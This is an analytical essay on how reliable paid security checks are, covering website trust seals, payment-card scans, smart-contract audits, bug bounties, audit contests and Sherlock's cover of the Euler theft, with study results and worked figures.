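An automated security scan is too cheap to be worth skipping, so the question is how good it is. In *Clubbing Seals*, Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues (2014) studied ten providers of website trust seals, including the antivirus brands McAfee and Norton. The seals cost between $84 and $2,388 a year, and the researchers found them on 8,302 websites.

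They built an online shop with twelve deliberate flaws and obtained seals or free trials from eight providers. One flaw was a textbook SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip database commands into an ordinary web request. Others allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker uses the site to run hostile code in another visitor's browser. Every page also had a hidden link to a malicious program that most antivirus engines recognised.

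The best scanner found five of the eleven flaws it could be expected to find. Two scanners found none, so the shop could display their seals immediately. Those two used tools that list a server's open connections and look for known files, which cannot find flaws in a shop's own code. Four of the eight providers offered to check for malware, but only two found the malicious program, and one of those needed direct access to the server first.

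Eleven or twelve flaws are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and a couple of them were unusual. But three commercially available general-purpose scanners found five, five and six of the eleven, so the task was not impossible. Van Goethem and colleagues suggest that seal providers may deliberately tolerate misses. Website owners who pay for a seal will be annoyed if a false alarm takes it away, so a provider has good reason to report only what it is sure of. Scanners on skill registries, where skill authors do not pay, tend to err the other way and flag many harmless skills. The two kinds of scanner differ in other ways too, but one would expect this difference in errors given who pays.

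The researchers also looked for flaws by hand. They asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission, and nine agreed. They spent at most eight hours on each site and found severe flaws in seven of the nine. In three of the four shops among them, they could order goods at any price they chose. They found a flaw in another shop when they first wrote to it, because the apostrophe in "don't" made its contact form return a database error.

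With only nine volunteers, the true share of sealed sites with severe flaws could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%, even if the volunteers were typical. They may not be, since owners who invite a free test may be more careful or more worried than others. A larger comparison points the same way. Van Goethem and colleagues matched 2,238 sealed sites to unsealed sites of the same category and similar popularity, and looked for nine signs of good or bad security practice. Only three differed significantly, and two of those favoured the unsealed sites. These signs reflect an owner's general care, not whether anyone could break in, but they give no reason to think that owners who buy seals are more careful.

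### When a seal disappears

If a scan finds a flaw and the site's owner does not fix it within a few days, most providers hide the seal rather than show a failing grade. The site then looks to shoppers like one that never bought a seal. But an attacker who checks the page every day can see that the seal has disappeared and infer that the site probably has a flaw.

Van Goethem and colleagues checked all 8,302 sites daily for two months. The seal disappeared or reappeared at least once on 333 of them and was never visible on 189. Some of these sites' owners had probably let their contracts lapse. For three providers, though, the researchers could tell a lapsed contract from a failed scan, and they judged 104 of those providers' client sites to be most likely vulnerable.

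Van Goethem explains in a separate summary that an attacker can get the provider to find a site's flaws. The attacker signs up for a free trial and asks the provider to scan a server that forwards every request to the target site. The provider then sends the attacker a report on the target's flaws.

It is hard to design a seal that informs shoppers without helping attackers. A seal that stays up whatever the scan finds, as Norton's did, gives shoppers no information, while one that disappears after a failed scan helps attackers choose targets. A short grace period before removal helps owners who make repairs quickly. MCP servers would have the same problem if a registry published failed security checks, because a careless developer's server would become a target at once. Publishing failed checks for malicious skills doesn't create this conflict, since nobody needs to protect them from attack.

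Owners could also cheat the scan. Each provider always scanned from the same internet addresses, so the researchers fooled every provider by adding two lines to their server's settings that sent visitors from those addresses to a plain, harmless page. This trick would take much less effort than fixing the shop's security flaws, and a thief who had broken into a site could use it to hide malware from the scanner. Providers could catch the trick by sometimes scanning from addresses that nobody can trace to them.

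### Payment-card scans

A seal is voluntary, but shops that accept payment cards have to pass a scan. Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard require every business that handles card details to follow their Data Security Standard, and a shop must show its bank that it does. Businesses with fewer than a million card transactions a year, which include most online shops, need only pass a quarterly scan by an outside company and fill in a questionnaire themselves. An outside scanner could check the answers to 31 of the 340 questions in the longest version of the questionnaire. A council set up by the card companies approves the scanning companies, but the shop chooses one and pays it.

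For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), Rahaman, Wang and Yao built a test shopping site with 35 flaws, 29 of which a scanner could detect from outside. They ordered scans from six companies, four of them on the council's approved list. They fixed only what each company required, had the site rescanned until it passed, and then counted the remaining flaws. They do not name the scanners because some of the companies' terms forbid publishing test results.

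| Scanner | Price per year | Approved by the council | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,995 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | $804 | No | 7 | 25 |
| 4 | $495 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | $236 | No | 16 | 20 |

All six companies certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. None detected the SQL injection or the cross-site scripting, or noticed that the shop sent login details without encryption. The companies also passed flaws they had seen. All six noticed that anyone on the internet could connect to the shop's database, which should mean automatic failure under the council's guidelines, but only two required a fix. Better detection would not solve that problem, because the companies had already found the flaw.

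Price was a poor guide to quality. Scanner 4 used scanner 1's technology and gave the same results for a sixth of the price, and the $250 scanner left fewer flaws than the one costing $2,995. Scanner 2 was the best choice for a good scan, but a merchant who only wanted a certificate would have avoided it, because passing required 21 repairs, compared with as few as three for other scanners. Scanner 2 also raised a false alarm that the researchers had to work around by changing the shop's code.

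In May 2019, Rahaman and colleagues ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 real websites that took card payments. They found at least one flaw that should have disqualified the site on 1,031 of them (86%). By far the most common, on 760 sites, was loading program code from other companies without checking it for tampering. They count this as a flaw that shops must fix, but five of the six scanners did not report it. Their totals imply that between 43% and 66% of the sites would still have failed without it. Less debatable flaws included sending sensitive information without encryption, on 169 sites, and leaving databases open to connections from the internet, on 59.

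Rahaman and colleagues also assumed that the sites had passed a scan, because banks require one. Some sites may never have sent in a report, in which case their banks were at fault for not noticing. Either way, the system let sites with security flaws take cards.

A member of the council told the researchers that it regularly warns or removes scanning companies after customers complain, and that it keeps changing its test sites so that companies cannot learn the answers. Ordinary seals have no such oversight. The approved scanners left 7 to 18 flaws and the two unapproved ones left 20 and 25, which is consistent with oversight doing some good, though six scanners are too few to prove anything. Customer complaints are a poor way to find lenient scanners, however, because a shop that passes too easily has no reason to complain.

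Scanners may have improved since these tests, so the error rates from 2014 and 2019 are weak evidence about any product on sale today. Rahaman and colleagues published the code of their test shop, which makes the experiment easy to repeat.

### Did seals sell anyway?

Sellers have reason to buy inaccurate seals if shoppers respond to them. Providers in the 2014 study advertised testimonials from clients whose sales had risen by 5% to 20%, but these are weak evidence because the providers chose which clients to feature. *The Value of Third-Party Assurance Seals in Online Retailing* (Özpolat, Gao and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment covering 9,098 shopping sessions at one online retailer, with strong evidence that shoppers were more likely to buy when shown a seal. Because the seal was randomly assigned, it probably caused the difference, though a large seal provider ran the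 experiment and the retailer may not be typical.

Özpolat and Jank found in *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals* that seals worked best for small retailers and for shoppers new to the site. Shoppers know least about the seller in these cases, so a seal could help them most if it were accurate and harm them most if it were not. They also found that showing more than two seals on a site could make shoppers less likely to complete a purchase.

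The surveys and laboratory studies that Van Goethem and colleagues review are less consistent. Some found that seals increased trust or the intention to buy. Others found that few people recognised seals, or that seals made no difference to trust. One found that seals eased shoppers' worries only after researchers had taught them about online threats and what seals meant.

None of this work shows that shoppers respond to a seal's accuracy, which they could hardly have judged. They may respond mainly to the brand. Norton and McAfee had by far the most customers of the ten providers in the 2014 study, and price had no apparent connection with popularity. During the study, McAfee changed its product so that a site could earn the seal by passing only a malware scan, without the earlier product's check for security flaws.

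In 2023, Baymard, a research company, surveyed shoppers about trust seals. According to TrustSignals' *Do Trust Badges Work?*, nearly 20 times as many shoppers said Norton's seal gave them the best sense of trust as said so of Thawte's or GeoTrust's, although one company owned all three and used the same certification for them. An invented seal, with a padlock and the words "Secure Checkout", did better than several real but little-known ones. This is a vendor's second-hand account, and what people say in a survey may not match what they buy. If the account is right, a shop could get much of the benefit of a seal by designing its own.

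## Smart-contract audits bought for a fixed fee

Auditors of smart contracts read the program itself, whereas a payment-card scanner tests a shop from outside. A shop can often keep a theft quiet, but thefts from a blockchain are hard to hide because anyone can watch the money move. Researchers can therefore check whether audited projects lose money less often than unaudited ones. A study of more than 4,000 projects found no reliable link between having an audit and avoiding a breach, though audits by the best-known firms may help.

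### What the client buys

Many audited contracts belong to decentralized finance (DeFi), services that let people lend, borrow and trade on a blockchain without a bank. The contracts may hold millions of dollars of users' deposits, and nobody can reverse a completed transaction. *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) puts the average loss from a breach at more than $20 million.

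The auditor begins by reading the code for known kinds of flaw and checking that it does what its developers intended. The auditor then runs software to search for common errors, and may also run the contract in a test environment. The auditor also looks for economic weaknesses, such as whether somebody could profit by manipulating a lending service's rules. The developers fix what the auditor finds and the auditor tests again, sometimes several times. The audit usually takes weeks, and the fee does not normally depend on the result.

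The law often requires a company to have its accounts audited by a licensed accountant who follows standards that regulators enforce. None of this applies to smart contracts. Anyone can put a contract on a public blockchain without permission, so a government has no obvious point at which to demand an audit. The trade is also young. Landsman and colleagues count a handful of auditors in 2020 and over a hundred by August 2025, and they compare decentralized finance to banking before governments regulated it. A common standard would also be hard to write, because contracts do very different things and, unlike company accounts, have no set format.

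A smart-contract audit report lists individual flaws, usually with a severity rating and advice on fixing each one, whereas an accountant's report gives a standard opinion on a company's finances. By mid-2023, 99 firms had published at least 8,749 smart-contract reports. The average report was about 20 pages long and listed 6.7 issues, including fewer than one major or critical issue. Clients had fixed about two thirds of the major issues by the time the report came out.

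Fees then started at about $250 at the cheapest firms and at $5,000 to $9,000 at several better-known ones. With the earlier figures and a 2% chance of exposure, an auditor charging $250 has reason to be honest only if the inspection costs it less than about $69. That would pay for about 40 minutes of skilled work at $100 an hour, or a lot of automated scanning.

Firms that a cryptocurrency ratings site ranked highly listed about nine more issues per report than other firms did. Some of this gap arises because the ranking favors detailed reports, and firms with good reputations may also attract projects with more code. Still, the firm with the most reports, about a fifth of the total, was among the cheapest, and its reports generally listed no issues. A reader cannot tell from such a report whether the code was sound or the auditors did not look very hard.

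Investors seem to welcome audits anyway. In 303 cases with price data, a project's token rose by an average of 2.8% to 4.6% in the first days after the report came out. Only larger projects tend to have traded tokens, so the figure may not hold for smaller ones. The rise was about the same whether a report listed many issues or few. Investors may be responding to the existence of an audit and not to its contents. They may also take a long list as a sign of both a flawed project and a thorough auditor, in which case the two effects might cancel out.

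In *DeFi Auditing*, Feng, Hitsch and colleagues interviewed DeFi users. Some found audit reports too technical to follow or could not find the information they wanted. The users thought audits were necessary, but most doubted that audits work well enough.

### Why audited projects have more breaches

Landsman and colleagues followed 4,108 DeFi projects that launched between January 2020 and January 2025. They linked the projects to nearly 10,000 audit reports and a list of more than 300 breaches. They found that 46% of the projects had an audit before launch and 4% suffered a breach within six months after launch. In the simplest analysis, audited projects had about 36% higher odds of a breach than unaudited ones.

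The more plausible explanation is that riskier projects buy more audits, not that audits cause breaches. About 25% of audited projects relied on an oracle, compared with 12% of unaudited projects. An oracle feeds outside data such as prices into a contract, which gives attackers something to manipulate. Audited projects were also twice as likely to run on several blockchains, and they held more money.

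An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 projects are risky, with a 10% chance of a breach, and 1,000 are safe, with a 1% chance. An audit halves the chance for either kind. If 800 of the risky projects and 200 of the safe ones buy an audit, the audited group will have 41 breaches and the unaudited group 28. Audited projects then look almost 50% more dangerous, even though each audit halved the risk.

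The same selection problem clouded the comparison of websites with and without trust seals. Landsman and colleagues tried several ways around it.

| Comparison | Method | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Any audit or none | Simple regression | Higher with an audit |
| Any audit or none | Matched pairs of projects | No significant difference |
| Any audit or none | FBI warning as an outside push | No significant difference |
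| Top-tier auditor or no audit | Simple regression | Higher with a top-tier auditor |
| Top-tier or other auditor | Correction for the choice to buy an audit | No significant difference |
| Top-tier auditor or not | Release of ChatGPT as an outside push | Lower with a top-tier auditor |
| Top-tier auditor or not | Mix of blockchains as an outside push | Lower with a top-tier auditor |
| Bounty programme or none | Simple regression | Lower with a bounty |
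| Bounty programme or none | Same project over time | Lower with a bounty |
| Bounty programme or none | Release of ChatGPT as an outside push | Lower with a bounty |

Landsman and colleagues paired 1,425 audited projects with unaudited ones of similar size, type and other recorded features. The audited projects still had slightly more breaches, but chance could easily explain the gap. The margin of error runs from about 18% lower odds of a breach to about 62% higher odds, so if the matching worked, a large benefit from the average audit is unlikely. But matching can only balance recorded features, and the researchers had no measure of, for example, how skilled the developers were or how worried they were about their own code.

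Landsman and colleagues used an FBI warning to estimate how audits affect security breaches. In August 2022 the FBI advised investors to check whether a DeFi project had been independently audited. The researchers expected the warning to matter most to projects whose token holders vote on how to run them, and these projects did become about 11 percentage points more likely to buy an audit. If the warning affected their security only by making them buy audits, any change in their breaches would show the effect of audits. The estimated effect was not significant, but its standard error was about four times the size of the estimate, so the result is compatible with audits being very helpful or very harmful.

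This work suggests that users learn little about the risk of a breach from the word "audited" if they don't know who did the audit, but the data don't show that audits do nothing.

### Do the best-known auditors do better?

Landsman and colleagues next split audits into those by "top-tier" firms and the rest, each covering about a quarter of the projects. In the simple regression, clients of top-tier firms had about 45% higher odds of a breach than unaudited projects. When the researchers compared only audited projects and corrected for the decision to buy an audit, clients of top-tier firms did no better or worse than the others.

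The evidence in favour of top-tier firms comes from two more indirect methods. One uses the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Landsman and colleagues reasoned that teams with public code on GitHub could use ChatGPT to check their own work and would feel less need for an expensive auditor. Such teams did become about 17 percentage points less likely to hire a top-tier firm. From later breaches, they estimate that top-tier audits lower the chance of a breach. They also estimate that these audits reduce losses, but that result is not statistically significant.

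This method assumes that ChatGPT affected these teams' security only through their choice of auditor, which is doubtful. ChatGPT may have helped the teams write safer code, in which case the method understates the effect of top-tier auditors. It may also have helped attackers study the teams' published code, in which case the method overstates that effect.

The other method uses differences between blockchains. On some, more projects let users vote on decisions, and Landsman and colleagues argue that such communities check each other's work and need top-tier auditors less. They again estimate that hiring a top-tier firm reduced both breaches and losses, but this analysis covers only 192 projects. If 4% of them suffered a breach, as in the full sample, the result depends on about eight breaches.

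Landsman and colleagues define "top-tier" in one place as the three firms with the largest share of recent projects, and in another as firms with consistently high market share and visibility. Neither definition measures how carefully a firm works, since a firm can become popular through low prices or good marketing. Which firms qualify also depends on which projects one counts. CertiK, which is in their top tier, wrote only about 6% of the 8,749 reports published by mid-2023, while two firms that charged about $300 or less wrote over 30%. Ranking firms purely by number of reports would have put those two at the top.

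Size may still be a fair proxy for quality, since DeAngelo's argument that a large auditor has more fees to lose applies here too. But three large firms, CertiK, PeckShield and Hacken, had all audited Poly Network, a service for moving assets between blockchains, before a hacker took more than $600 million from it in August 2021 and later returned most of the money. A more convincing test of quality would be to give auditors contracts with planted flaws, as researchers did with the providers of website seals, and count how many each one finds.

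### Bounty programmes

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a defect, with larger payments for more severe ones. Most fixed-fee audits take place before a project launches, and most bounty programmes start afterwards. Landsman and colleagues found that bounties were associated with fewer breaches and smaller losses under all three methods they used, so the evidence looks more consistent than it does for audits.

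Timing could produce much of this result, though. Nearly 80% of breaches happen in a project's first six months, so a project that adopts a bounty later would probably have had fewer breaches after that point anyway. Some projects also adopt a bounty because they have just had a breach. The share of projects with a bounty rises by 15 to 20 percentage points after a breach, from about 10%. Projects that adopt one for this reason will have a breach before adoption and probably none after, whether or not the bounty works. The regressions control for the calendar year but, judging by their list of variables, not for the project's age.

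The estimate based on ChatGPT also has problems. Taken literally, it means that a bounty cuts the chance of a breach by 28 percentage points, several times the risk that most projects faced to begin with. Landsman and colleagues also used the same event to study top-tier auditors. The bounty estimate requires that the event affected security only through bounties, while the auditor estimate requires that it did so only through the choice of auditor, and these can't both be true. The direction of the effect may be right, since a bounty keeps many people looking at code that is in use, but the size is not credible.

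### The claim that 92% of hacked contracts had an audit

Critics of audits often cite the claim in *Smart Contract Audits Have Failed* (Fang, 2023) that 91.96% of the smart contracts hacked in 2022 had been audited. Fang runs AnChain.AI, which sells a security-monitoring product and argues that projects should spend less of their budgets on audits alone.

Even if the figure is correct, it is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all contracts were audited. The table shows what the figure would imply for different shares.

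| Share of all contracts with an audit | Breach rate of audited contracts compared with unaudited ones |
|---|---|
| 46% | 13 times as high |
| 75% | 4 times as high |
| 92% | The same |
| 99% | About one ninth as high |

The figure would therefore reflect very well on auditors if nearly every contract worth robbing had an audit, and very badly if only half did. Fang does not report what share of these contracts had audits. The 46% that Landsman and colleagues report gives small and large projects equal weight, but thieves prefer large projects, which are more likely to have audits.

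Other counts of hacked projects that had been audited are far lower. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) found that 105 of 218 hacked projects (48%) had at least one public audit, including 23 of 46 in 2022, the year that Fang studied. Feng and colleagues looked at attacks up to April 2022 and traced under a quarter of the exploited flaws to audited projects. The sources probably differ in which incidents they include and what they accept as an audit. Beyer's 48% is close to the 46% of all projects with an audit. If both figures covered the same set of projects, this would mean that audited projects had breaches about as often as others, but they cover different sets, and Beyer's includes exchanges and wallet companies.

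### Losses that code audits do not cover

A good audit can also leave a project exposed. Beyer, who works for the audit firm Oak Security, compared 23,818 findings published by 22 audit firms with the causes of the 218 attacks. The attacks took place between January 2022 and March 2026 and cost about $7.76 billion. Attackers took 49.6% of that money by stealing private keys (the secret codes that control accounts), deceiving staff, compromising outside software or taking over a project's voting system. Auditors reviewing a contract's code would rarely see these problems.

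In the largest theft, in February 2025, thieves took about $1.44 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Several people had to approve any large transfer, and the thieves tricked them into approving a disguised change to the contract that held the money. Auditors had examined the contract, but not the screen on which staff approved transactions. An audited MCP server could fail in a similar way if somebody stole its developer's password and published a malicious update.

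The 49.6% share depends heavily on a few incidents. Without Bybit it falls to about 38%. Beyer describes the $624 million theft from the Ronin network in 2022 as a theft of keys but seems to have counted it under another heading, because the total for key thefts that year is only $502 million. Including it would raise the share to about 58%. Key thefts make up only 32% of incidents, so a typical victim is more likely to have lost money in some other way.

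Beyer also finds that logic errors, poor code quality and unchecked inputs make up 37.6% of audit findings but only 3.8% of losses. This gap could mean that auditors spend their time on the wrong things, or that audits work, because developers who fix a flaw before launch do not lose money to it. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, and Beyer warns that the findings and the attacks come from different populations.

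Beyer's best evidence that audits fail mostly on scope is a list of the twelve largest losses at audited projects, nine of which Beyer puts outside what an audit normally covers. One of the nine, an $80 million theft from the lending projects Fei and Rari, seems to be there by mistake, which would still leave eight of the twelve. That theft exploited reentrancy, a well-known coding flaw that lets an attacker's program call a contract again before the contract has updated its records, and so withdraw the same money repeatedly.

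In the remaining cases the flaw was in the code, but the audits did not cover the exact version or path that the attacker used. Six firms had done ten audits of the lending service Euler, according to Fang, when an attacker took nearly $200 million from it in March 2023. To rely on an audit, a buyer needs to know which version of the code the auditor examined and what has changed since.

Feng and colleagues examined the audit reports of 43 projects that attackers later exploited. In 25 cases the report did not mention the exploited flaw. In another 11 the auditors had looked for that type of flaw but missed it. In the other seven the report had identified the flaw, but only two of the projects had fixed it. Three had left it alone, one had fixed it in part, and the outcome for the last was unclear. Users could have learned something useful from these reports, but an "audited" badge would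 have looked the same for all 43 projects.

### Flaws that automated tools miss

Cheap audits rely heavily on automated tools. In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security*, Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues ran five free tools on the contracts behind 127 real attacks, which had caused $2.3 billion in losses. The tools could have prevented 11 of the attacks, all involving reentrancy, which accounted for $149 million of the losses. Another 21 attacks were of types that at least one tool was supposed to detect, but the tools missed them. The tools also produced many warnings that seemed to be false alarms.

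In *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues studied 516 flaws from 2021 and 2022, most of them from contests in which independent reviewers compete to find flaws in a project's code before launch. Of the 341 contest flaws that an outsider could have exploited for money, 79.5% were of kinds that no existing tool could detect. The proportion was the same among 44 flaws in contracts already in use.

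Automated tools miss many flaws mainly because they need a rule for what counts as wrong. A rule against reentrancy applies to any contract, but many costly flaws violate what one particular contract was supposed to do. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Redacted Cartel, whose contract let an owner allow somebody else to spend a set number of tokens. Suppose Alice had allowed Bob to spend ten of hers. Eve could then ask the contract to move zero tokens from Alice to Bob, and because of one wrong variable name, the contract would record that Eve could also spend ten of Alice's tokens. The flaw survived several rounds of auditing, including checks by automated tools, before an honest hacker found it and received $560,000.

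These results are a few years old and concern tools that work by fixed rules or by trying many inputs. An AI model may have different limits, because it can read a project's documentation and form some idea of what the code should do. Chaliasos and colleagues surveyed 49 practitioners, and 76% of the auditors among them said they spent at most a fifth of their audit time on tools. If that is typical of careful work, a price that covers only an automated scan pays for a small part of an audit.

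### What a breach costs the auditor

Projects become choosier about auditors after a breach or a large theft elsewhere. Landsman and colleagues found that after a breach, clients of smaller firms were much more likely to move to a top-tier firm, and unaudited projects were more likely to hire one for the first time. After six of the largest thefts elsewhere, new projects that used oracles became about five percentage points more likely to choose a top-tier auditor and five points less likely to choose a smaller one.

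The auditor of a breached project also loses business, but not for long. Three months after a breach, the auditor's market share was about 4.2 percentage points lower, a fifth of the average share of the six top-tier firms in the analysis. At six and twelve months there was no significant loss. With only six firms these estimates are rough, but they suggest a much weaker penalty than the loss of all future business assumed in the earlier condition for honesty. An auditor that loses a fifth of its sales for three months loses about 5% of a year's revenue.

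The market also does not seem to punish carelessness in particular. The estimate covers every breach at a client, including thefts of keys that no code review would have prevented, so a careful auditor may lose almost as much business as a careless one. Publicity may matter more than the quality of the original audit. After the Poly Network theft, CertiK's share of new projects fell from about 35% to 25% and then recovered, while Hacken's fell from 15–20% to below 5% and stayed there. Landsman and colleagues note that CertiK published a detailed technical account of the attack within 48 hours, while Hacken dealt mainly with its clients in private, but three firms and one theft are not enough to establish that this caused the difference.

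Users who lose their deposits usually have no claim on the auditor, which keeps its fee. About 71% of published reports include a legal disclaimer.

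## Auditors paid by result or liable for failure

Three kinds of contract tie payment to the result, unlike a fixed fee. In an audit contest, a project puts up a prize pool before launch, and independent researchers share it according to the flaws they find. Bug bounties pay for flaws found in code already in use. Under audit cover, the auditor agrees to compensate a project if somebody exploits code that passed its audit.

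Contests and bounties reward careful work, but if nobody reports a flaw, buyers can't tell whether the code is sound or nobody checked it. Cover for losses could help, because an auditor who hadn't checked the code would be risking its own money. However, in the best-known case, the theft from the lending service Euler in March 2023, cover paid about 2% of the loss.

### How a contest divides its prize

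Code4rena ran the first contests in 2021. A project published its code, and researchers had a few weeks to submit flaws. According to Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* (2024), the prize depends on how severe a flaw is and how few people found it.

Sherlock, a rival company, published its formula, which gave 5 shares of the pool for a high-severity flaw, 1 for a medium one and none for anything less severe. If n people reported the same flaw, each got that number of shares multiplied by 0.9^(n − 1)/n. The table applies the formula to a $100,000 contest, after Sherlock has set aside 3% for the first person to report each flaw.

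| Flaw | Severity | People who reported it | Shares for each | Prize for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 1 | 5 | $47,200 |
| B | High | 4 | 0.911 | $8,600 |
| C | Medium | 2 | 0.45 | $4,250 |
| D | Medium | 4 | 0.182 | $1,720 |

The only finder of flaw A earns more than the four finders of flaw B combined, which gives auditors a reason to look where others don't. The factor of 0.9 discourages people from reporting one flaw under several names. If the finder of flaw A reported it under two names, the finder's total prize would fall to about $44,700.

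If the prize pool is fixed, a single medium flaw in otherwise sound code could win all of it, so some sponsors release more of the money when researchers find more serious flaws. The Ethereum Foundation's 2025 contest on Fusaka, an upgrade to the Ethereum blockchain, had a pool of $2 million, but only $50,000 was available if researchers found nothing worse than low-severity flaws (*Ethereum Fusaka Audit Competition*). Code4rena's standard terms refunded 96% of the pool if nobody found a high or medium flaw, according to Tong's *Code4rena will run audit contests for free*. The other 4% went to the best reports on minor issues, and the project paid the judge separately.

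In April 2026, Sherlock's *Contests* listed one prize pool of $550,000 and another of $13,500. Audit contests now seem to be in decline. Code4rena announced on 13 May 2026 that it would close (ThreatCluster's *Immunefi Takes Over Code4rena's Clients After Platform Shutdown*), although its owner had stopped charging platform fees. It had run at least 512 audits, in which researchers found 1,607 high-severity flaws, about three per audit, according to API Evangelist's *Code4rena*. By October, Sherlock had marked its contest pages as deprecated and replaced them with a service that combines AI auditors with human researchers.

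### Standing bounties

A bounty costs a project little until somebody finds a flaw. According to Sherlock's guide for investors, projects with its early cover had to offer bounties of up to $1 million, limited to 10% of the damage a flaw could do. A flaw that put $3 million at risk would earn its finder up to $300,000, and a project using Sherlock's own bounty platform would also pay Sherlock a tenth of that. For a flaw that put $100 million at risk, the $1 million cap would limit the reward to 1% of what a thief could take.

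Immunefi, a large bounty platform for blockchain projects, paid about $13.45 million for 837 valid reports in the first half of 2026, or roughly $16,000 each (The Block, *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026*). Most of the money goes to a few reports. When Immunefi's total payouts stood at $100.2 million, 641 critical flaws accounted for $88.3 million, an average of about $138,000, while medium flaws averaged about $4,600 (The Block). The total had reached $143.1 million by the end of July 2026 (The Block, *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July*, 2026).

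Losses are far larger than bounty rewards. Thieves took about $972 million in the first half of 2026 and $742.5 million in September, according to Immunefi's *Research*. These totals are a poor measure of whether bounties work, because nobody knows how much the reported flaws would have cost, and many thefts use stolen keys rather than faulty code. Landsman and colleagues found fewer breaches at projects with bounties, though much of that difference may come from timing.

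### Sherlock and Euler

When Sherlock audited a project, it could also sell the project cover. Investors called stakers funded the cover by depositing digital dollars in a shared pool for at least six months. They earned about 20% a year, half of it in Sherlock's own tokens. A single claim could take at most half the pool. Nexus Mutual, a member-owned provider of similar cover, paid a quarter of the part of any claim above $500,000. On a $10 million payout, the stakers would lose $7.625 million and Nexus Mutual $2.375 million. Cover applied only to flaws in the contract's code, so a project whose keys were stolen would get nothing. A committee of seven, most of them outside experts, decided claims, and a project could appeal to a vote by holders of a separate digital token.

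Euler let users deposit and borrow cryptocurrency. Borrowers had to keep enough collateral to cover their debts. If they fell short, someone else could take over the debt and receive the collateral at a discount. In 2022 Euler added a function, donateToReserves, that let users give part of their deposits to the service's reserves. The function did not check whether donors could still cover their debts afterwards.

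WatchPug reviewed the change for Sherlock in July 2022 and missed the flaw, according to CryptoRank. Veridise, another audit firm, explains that the missing check was easy to overlook because exploiting it was only profitable in combination with the discount. Some of Euler's six auditors had seen only part of the code. Omniscia, for example, said it had examined only Euler's connection to an outside price service.

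The flaw remained in the live code for eight months despite a $1 million bounty (OODA Loop). On 13 March 2023 an attacker used a very large short-term loan to build up a position on Euler. The attacker then gave away enough collateral to make that position insolvent and bought the remaining collateral at a discount, stealing $197 million in total.

According to Rekt's *Euler Finance*, Sherlock accepted responsibility for missing the flaw and approved a claim the next day. The table compares the sums involved with the loss.

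| | Amount | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen from Euler | $197 million | 100% |
| Cover that Euler originally announced | $10 million | 5.1% |
| Maximum cover at the time of the theft | $7 million | 3.6% |
| Claim that Sherlock approved | $4.5 million | 2.3% |
| Amount Sherlock had paid by 14 March | $3.3 million | 1.7% |

The $4.5 million claim was below the $7 million maximum because of a limit tied to the size of the staking pool (The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023)). If the limit was still half the pool, the pool held about $9 million. Nexus Mutual rejected Sherlock's first claim for Nexus's share because Sherlock had not subtracted the $500,000 deductible, then paid $1 million on the second (Nexus Mutual's *Euler Finance Exploit*). That is exactly a quarter of the $4 million left after the deductible, which suggests that Sherlock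 eventually paid the full $4.5 million. The stakers' share would then be $3.5 million.

Euler's users got their money back because the thief returned it. In April 2023 they could reclaim assets worth about $223 million at that day's prices, according to CoinDesk's *Euler Finance Lets Users Redeem Recovered Funds Following $200M Theft* (2023). If the thief had kept the money, the payout would have covered a little over two cents of each dollar lost.

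Cover can give an auditor a reason to be careful even if it repays little. Suppose a careful review costs $100,000 more than a careless one and cuts the chance of a successful attack from 4% to 1%. With cover of $4.5 million, the careful review saves the auditor an average of $135,000 in claims. The extra care pays for itself if the cover exceeds about $3.3 million. But this assumes that whoever decides how careful to be also pays the claim. In the Euler case, stakers and Nexus Mutual funded the payout, not the reviewers who missed the flaw.

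### Smaller cover since 2023

A shared pool can also run out if several projects suffer thefts at about the same time. Sherlock's guide for stakers describes a pool of about $11 million and six covered projects. If each had the maximum cover, Sherlock would have promised $33 million, though most had less, according to the guide. Two large claims could use up most of the pool. They are more likely to coincide than if thefts were independent, because an auditor that overlooks one kind of flaw will probably overlook it for several clients. According to Sherlock's *Payout Flow*, stakers who withdraw before a payout avoid the loss, so those whose lock-up ends between a theft and the payout have good reason to leave.

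When it launched its contests, Sherlock offered up to $10 million of cover on every audit. Its current product, Shield, offers at most $500,000 to projects that Sherlock selects, and Sherlock does not guarantee that the money will be available. It also warns users not to assume they will get any of it, because its agreements are with project teams.

The amount of Shield cover depends on what the audit found. Sherlock counts one point for each medium flaw and five for each high one, then multiplies the total by a factor for the type of audit. For example, a staffed audit that finds two high flaws and three medium ones scores 13 points, multiplied by 1.5 to give 19.5, and the project can get $10,000 of cover. A project with no points can get the full $500,000, and one with 30 or more gets $1,000.

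This design is sensible in that Sherlock risks the most on code in which it found nothing, where a buyer has most reason to wonder whether anybody looked. But a "best efforts" audit, which may take place without proper preparation, has a factor of 2, and that makes no difference when the audit finds nothing. Unless Sherlock turns such projects down, a hurried audit that finds nothing earns as much cover as a thorough one that finds nothing. And in the earlier example, with $500,000 of cover, an auditor who spends an extra $100,000 on care can expect to gain only $15,000 from it.

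### Bad reports, disputes and unpaid rewards

Paying for flaws also attracts reports of flaws that don't exist. Sherlock received hundreds of invalid reports in every contest. It withheld prizes from researchers until they had submitted at least two valid reports and at least 20% of their reports were valid. The problem also occurs outside blockchains. The security company Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 reports (19%) submitted to its public bounty programme since 2017. AI models now make invalid reports easier to write, but somebody still has to check them.

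Bad and duplicate reports can also mislead buyers if a platform counts them as findings. Zellic, which owned Code4rena, describes a competitor's sales presentation that claimed 248 high-severity findings in a contest with a $60,000 pool. A contest of that size usually covers about 3,000 lines of code, which would mean one high-severity flaw every 12 lines. Zellic suspects that the competitor counted the same flaws many times.

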